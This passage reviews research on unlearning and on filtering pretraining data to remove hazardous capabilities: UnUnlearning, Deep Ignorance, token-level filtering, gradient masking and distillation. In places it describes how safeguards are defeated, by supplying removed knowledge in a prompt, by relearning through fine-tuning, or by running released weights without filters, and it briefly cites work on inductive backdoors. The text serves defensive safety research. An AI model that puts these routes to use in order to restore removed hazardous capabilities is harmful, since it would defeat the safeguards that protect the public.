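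Later research suggests that models can draw very broad conclusions from narrow data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes a model that learned to use outdated names for birds and then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Although this example concerns behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge, it bears on what a developer can foresee. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* points out that explaining such a result afterwards is different from predicting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge is not fully understood.

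### Supplying the missing piece in a prompt

A user can also give the model the knowledge it lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this defeats even perfect unlearning when the aim is to control what a model can be used for. Their example defines three animals using six basic features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a large, striped cat, and a zebra is a large, striped animal that gallops.

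Suppose a developer forbids the subject of tigers and removes the concept completely. The model must keep "large" and "striped" in order to reason about zebras, and it still knows about cats. A user can then describe a large striped cat, under any name, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed material, the argument is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

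No unlearning method can prevent this, because a model that had never encountered tigers would respond to the description in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They accept that filters also have limits, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

The argument is sound within limits, but its example makes the missing piece very small. The tiger consists only of features the model already has, as in the strong version of the composition claim, so one sentence restores it. That sentence wouldn't tell the model that tigers swim well or live alone, because neither follows from being a large striped cat, so the user would have to supply those facts too. The argument is therefore strongest where a short description lets the model use a lot of knowledge it has retained. Where the model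 lacks many independent details, a user who could supply them all would have much less need of the model.

Shumailov and colleagues include documents a model can retrieve in its knowledge, so a search tool could supply the missing material even if the user doesn't know it. And once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter.

*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, and models don't always fully use the information in a prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their distance examples in a prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities, though they didn't let it reason in writing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even frontier reasoning models didn't completely solve a task that required learning a structure from the prompt and then applying it, though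 many did markedly better than open-weight models. An unlearned model with the missing material in its prompt may therefore still do worse than the original.

### From facts to hazardous skills

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a model using reasoning to rebuild a harmful capability it had truly lost. The existing evidence comes from facts about family relations, buildings, cities and characters in novels, together with signs of leakage on hazardous questions. How far this evidence applies to harmful capabilities depends mainly on whether the missing material follows from what the model still knows. A model can work out who somebody's siblings are from who their parents are, but it can't work out the year the World Health Organization began from other dates. A practical skill usually combines details that follow from general principles with details that are known only because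 somebody tried several possibilities and found out which one worked.

Skills also involve longer chains than those Wei and colleagues tested, which had at most three facts. If a model infers each step of a 20-step procedure correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole procedure right only 36% of the time. Feedback can improve these odds a great deal. A model that writes a program can run it and correct the mistakes, whereas a mistake in a bread recipe may not show until the bread is baked. Reconstruction is therefore more plausible for software than for laboratory work.

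Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and seldom write down. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but may not be able to explain how. A model trained on text probably never learned much tacit knowledge, so unlearning can't remove it and reasoning from other texts is unlikely to supply it. If the model deduced the written part of a procedure, a novice using it would face the same practical difficulties as one who had read it elsewhere.

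*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes an experiment that could use harmless material to measure how well a model rebuilds a removed skill. A researcher would remove a well-known text-search method from the model, along with every explanation and intermediate result that leads to it. The model would then have to work out an efficient method from first principles and write a program, which hidden tests would check. Yang proposes the experiment to find out whether models can make discoveries, and has not yet run it.

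Two problems would affect the result. In mathematics, the theorem follows from the axioms, so researchers would have to decide how much supporting knowledge to remove. A model that succeeded might also have remembered the method instead of working it out, because unlearning often leaves knowledge behind. A model that had never seen the material would avoid the second problem. Willison, who writes a blog about language models, describes a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its developers have suggested testing whether such models can come up with things that people discovered later.

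Better reasoners should be more likely to reconstruct missing facts that follow from what remains, because they can find longer chains of inference and catch more of their own mistakes. The direct evidence is thin and mixed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave both models, but the two may differ in much besides reasoning. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) taught models new facts and measured how far they extended them to related things, but found that larger models generalised less from the same training data, perhaps because they memorised the individual facts faster. Those models had at most seven billion parameters, and neither comparison let the models reason in writing. A direct test would give a weaker and a stronger reasoner the same retained facts and compare how much of the missing material each recovers.

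## Training experiments: leaving data out, separating knowledge, starting afresh

The most direct test of the strong version is to train a new model without the harmful material and see whether it has the capability anyway. Training is expensive, so these experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Leaving out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, training 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model trained on all the text and others on filtered versions. The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the topics behind WMDP's biology questions. The strict version drops every document that contains two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version does the same for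 most of the training, but in the short final stage a classifier reviews the flagged documents and lets about half of them through. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and even the most elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

The team first had to deal with a weakness in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and three language models each scored above 50% when given only the answer options. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without the question. It also used a second format, which gave the tested model no list of options and compared the probabilities it assigned to each of the four answers separately. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

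| | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the model had to judge each answer separately, filtering removed essentially all of its advantage over guessing, so its remaining knowledge of biology gave it no measurable help. This is strong evidence against the strong version of the claim for knowledge of this kind. Filtering did little or no harm to the models' general ability.

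The multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret, because the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. They may have ruled out wrong answers using ordinary biology, which would be a modest form of composition. They may also have learned from documents that the filter missed, or used remaining clues in the answer options. Clues are probably part of the explanation, because when the team trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the hazardous topics, the scores often rose. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the models got better at exploiting features of the test.

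A defender of the strong version could object that the filter removed benign parts too. Its list includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", and in a test on a varied set of labelled documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target topics. The filtered models may have failed to assemble the knowledge because they lacked some of the ordinary virology it depends on. Results from the team's other filters partly address this objection. When the classifier reviewed flagged documents throughout training, which let more harmless biology through, the scores were still only 35.3% and 25.7%. But the team deliberately erred towards removing too much, so nobody has yet tested a model that had all of the benign virology and none of the harmful virology.

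Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text gave a clearer result. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise, but a model treated with the unlearning method Circuit Breakers quickly lost its protection. If harmless text could help a model assemble the missing knowledge from its parts, the filtered models should have improved too. The treated model must therefore have recovered knowledge it had kept.

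The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training, or about 300 million tokens, on the hazardous-biology papers themselves. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, although O'Brien and colleagues note that it is not very large in absolute terms.

Supplying the missing information in the prompt was much more effective. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as Shumailov and colleagues would have predicted. The models could evidently still read and use biology, and lacked only the particular information. But the questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could carry out a long and difficult task from a set of documents. Adding Circuit Breakers to the filtered models stopped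 them from answering even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both the abstract and further training.

### Medicine without medical text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents because medical phrases also appear in documents about other subjects. They first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder trained on a Gemma model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to such a token and activated at least one medical feature. They used these labels to train a small classifier, which then marked the medical tokens in the whole training text. During training, they either prevented the model from learning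 from the marked tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam. Their scores fell slightly in biology and were unaffected in other subjects. They could still produce medical words but hardly ever used them correctly. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Evidently, a model can know what bones and bacteria are and still lack medical knowledge. However, the classifier would also have removed many basic medical terms that a defender of the strong version might count among the parts.

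Rathi and Radford measured the loss by calculating how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. It would need about 1/7,000 of the full amount to match the placeholder method, and about 1/30 to match filtering whole documents. Much of the medicine that a model seems to know after document filtering may therefore come from stray sentences in documents about other subjects. They recall a similar surprise with GPT-2, which knew some basic French after training on English web pages that contained occasional French quotations. An unexpected capability may come from a small amount of relevant text left in the training data, and anyone claiming that a model assembled the capability from harmless parts has to rule this out.

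Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. If capabilities were mainly combinations of benign parts, one might expect the reverse, since larger models learn the parts better and should combine them more easily. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on subjects including cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that a small model's progress in any subject is mostly progress in general language, which it can also learn from other text. A larger model has already learned the general patterns, so more of its remaining progress comes from knowledge specific to the subject. This is a conjecture, but it fits the weak version well.

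How much the shared parts contribute depends heavily on the subject. Roland and colleagues also trained small models on simple children's stories, leaving out certain themes. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training. A story about a deadline is made almost entirely of things found in other stories. For medicine, the corresponding figure was 1/7,000 of training. The models differed greatly in size, but size alone probably doesn't explain so wide a gap.

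The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples a filter misses. Such models may also infer more from scattered hints, much as GPT-3.5 identified cities from their distances to other places.

### Why colours and shapes recombine

Image generators behave differently. In 2023 Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models on computer-made pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size. They left certain combinations out of the training pictures, and the models learned to draw them anyway. To draw a combination correctly, a model has to get every attribute right, so its success rate is roughly the product of its success rates on each attribute. A model that gets each of three attributes right 50% of the time draws about 13% of combinations correctly, while one that gets each right 90% of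 the time draws about 73% correctly. The ability to combine attributes can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though accuracy on each attribute improves gradually.

In 2024 Park and colleagues intervened on such a model's internal representations and found that it can learn to control an attribute before ordinary prompts elicit that ability. A developer who tested the model only with prompts at that stage would wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability. For realistic pictures, the closest later evidence is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of older and newer generators, but those generators may have seen similar scenes in training. The experiments with shapes excluded that possibility by design.

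*Safety by Design* (2024), guidance from the child-protection organisation Thorn and its partner All Tech Is Human, advises AI developers to keep images of children apart from adult material in training data, because models can combine concepts that they learned separately.

Colours and shapes can be recombined because they are independent. A model that has learned ten colours, ten shapes and how to put a colour on a shape can draw all 100 combinations, because a prompt such as "red triangle" specifies the combination. Ten organisations and ten founding years also make 100 possible pairs, but only ten are true, and you can't tell which ten from general knowledge of organisations and years. The model also has to learn those ten pairs, because a question about when an organisation was founded leaves the model to supply the year.

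The strong version is therefore nearly correct for a scene such as underage drinking and mostly wrong for facts. Practical skills will usually fall in between.

Filtering training data may work less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and then gave the models safety training. These models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but fails for tendencies that need no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford make the related point that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the words such text uses, only in other contexts. An insult, like the red triangle in the picture experiments, is a new arrangement of familiar parts. This explanation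 is plausible, but it rests on comparing separate studies, and nobody has tested it in a single experiment.

### Giving a subject its own parameters

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted documents, and it removes the knowledge for every user. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called selective gradient masking. The model trains on all the data, but what it learns about the unwanted subject goes into parameters that the developer can switch off later.

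Before training, the developer reserves a few parameters in every layer. For documents labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, the model uses all its parameters, but training changes only the reserved ones. For documents confidently labelled as something else, the reserved parameters are temporarily set to zero, so the rest of the model is trained to work without them. All other documents train the whole model normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

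Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. For biology, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. The table shows how much performance each model lost in each area, expressed as the share of training computation an ordinary model could skip and still perform equally well. A negative figure means the model did better than the ordinary one.

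| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without biology articles | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Without biology and related articles | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The related sciences lost only 7% when the biology articles were removed, while biology itself lost about 95%. The related sciences therefore use some biology, but a model learns little biology from studying them. Both filtered models improved on culture and history because other articles replaced the missing ones.

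Masking removed the most biology, but it harmed the related sciences more than leaving out the biology articles did. Medical articles contain much biology, and masking seems to draw some of that biology into the reserved parameters even though the articles aren't labeled as biology. Shilov and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method captures unwanted material that wasn't labeled, but it would be a drawback for someone who wanted to keep the medical knowledge.

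They measured this drawing-in effect more precisely in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. The effect was stronger in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

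The model with masking also took longer to relearn biology. An ordinary model treated with RMU regained its original performance on biology after retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text. The model with masking needed 92 million, about the same as the two filtered models. The masked model was therefore hardly closer to knowing biology than a model that had never read the articles, which is what removing the knowledge requires.

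In follow-up work, Roland and colleagues gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Whichever modules were switched off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data. When half of the training text had no labels, the model with modules switched off performed on the unwanted subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. They accept that an unwanted capability that overlaps heavily with wanted ones may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method.

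These methods build the weak version into the model. When the model processes text about biology, the reserved parameters work together with all the others, so they need to store only what the others don't provide. So few reserved parameters are enough that the knowledge specific to biology must be compactly storable. Ordinary training doesn't encourage compact storage, so an ordinary model may spread this knowledge across many parameters.

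### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Researchers had long suspected that entanglement causes the collateral damage of unlearning, but earlier studies compared different forget sets or unlearning methods on the same model. Other differences between the sets or methods could have explained the results. Wybitul and colleagues instead varied only the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, masking gradients for biology during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They never switched off the reserved parameters, so the models kept their knowledge of biology.

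To check that masking had separated biology from other subjects, the team compared final-layer activations for articles on each, using three statistical measures of the distance between two sets of points. All three showed more separation with more masking. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, leaving three models more entangled and three less. The team also compared general subjects with the sciences closest to biology. The distance between these should have stayed about the same, because masking treated them alike, but it grew too, by a third or a quarter as much. The team suspects that masking also moved the biology in articles on medicine and chemistry.

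They then applied three unlearning methods to each model: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularisation and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent lowers the probability of biology text, concentrating on the words that the model predicts most confidently, and also trains on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. None of the methods was given information about which parameters were reserved. The table compares the damage once each model's error on biology had risen by the same fixed amount.

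| | Damage to general subjects, most entangled model compared with least entangled | Damage to related sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear pattern |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times as much | slightly more |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest support. Under this method, the two groups of models separated cleanly on both general subjects and the related sciences, even though it had no training text from the related sciences to protect them. The ratio for RMU is just as large, but it reflects a small difference because RMU did very little damage to any of the models. The model with 20% masking also broke the pattern by doing about as well under RMU as the least entangled group, although by the measures of separation it belongs with the others. For weight divergence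 regularisation, the difference was within the margin of error.

As Wybitul and colleagues caution, masking may have changed more than entanglement. It likely also changed where the model stores a subject, since it was designed to concentrate the subject in a few parameters. Unlearning may do less damage when its target is concentrated, even if the representations overlap as much as before. They also trained only one model at each level of masking and repeated only the unlearning, so their results don't show how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

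Even with these limits, the experiment makes collateral damage weaker evidence of composition, because unlearning the same biology did heavy damage in one model and much less in another. The damage that remained in the least entangled models may come from parts that biology shares with other subjects, but it may equally come from imperfect separation or imprecise unlearning methods.

### Starting from fresh weights

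In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell whether an unlearned model relearns quickly because it kept something specific or because its general abilities help. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then used distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, to make the bilingual model imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same outputs.

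The three models now behaved alike, and the team trained all of them on Korean. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the other two learned it. The model that started from random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the English-only model. The team found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction and lost multiplication and division.

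General ability can't explain the difference, because all three models had learned English equally well and gave the same answers. The formerly bilingual model's outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly, but the old weights must have retained some Korean ability that no longer affected what the model wrote, so it had only suppressed its Korean. Under the strong version, it could not have retained anything the other two lacked, since the benign parts would be the whole capability and all three models had them.

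The result does not show whether the residue was vocabulary, grammar or something less recognisable. Korean also made up half of the bilingual model's training text, so it may have left a much larger residue than a narrow hazardous subject would.

In the arithmetic experiment, the model that had learned only addition and subtraction still had to learn multiplication from examples, even though whole numbers can in principle be multiplied by repeated addition. Having the parts was not enough without knowing how to combine them, at least for a small model that did not write out its reasoning.

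Developers don't usually have an ideal model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. A student with fresh weights again relearned the removed material more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student learns only from its teacher's outputs, which no longer show the capability, so it doesn't inherit the residue in the teacher's weights. The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still scored 6.8% on multiplication and division and had dropped to 62% on addition and subtraction. Another teacher, trained to spread its probability evenly over possible answers, scored 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student.

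Training a student from nothing costs a great deal, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to give up and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learned to imitate the undamaged one. Larger values of α made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on the repair, as one might expect if the residue was spread over many weights. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

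The method also slowed relearning of the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. However, the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and some other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving general performance. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too briefly, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

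Distilling into a student with fresh weights helps only when some component of the capability can be left out of the teacher's outputs. If an image generator refuses to combine children, drinking and wine, a student could still learn each concept from it and might combine them on request. None of these experiments tried distillation on a capability made up entirely of benign concepts.

### Filtering in practice

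Several large developers now filter their training data for safety but have published few details. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had explained exactly what or how much it removed, or how it checked that the filter had worked. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work. Anthropic has also published an experiment on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Roland and colleagues describe as highly effective.

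Strict filtering also deprives doctors and security researchers of useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and keeping a complete one for trusted users. The developer would not have to train the second model from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early in training and the missing material could be added back fairly efficiently. Roland and colleagues' modules would serve the same purpose within a single model. In their experiment with five combinations of subjects, one training run replaced five. They add that the method would take considerable work to put into production, which developers may prefer to avoid.

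The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from a new language model's training text. It mentions no filter for hazardous science and lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.
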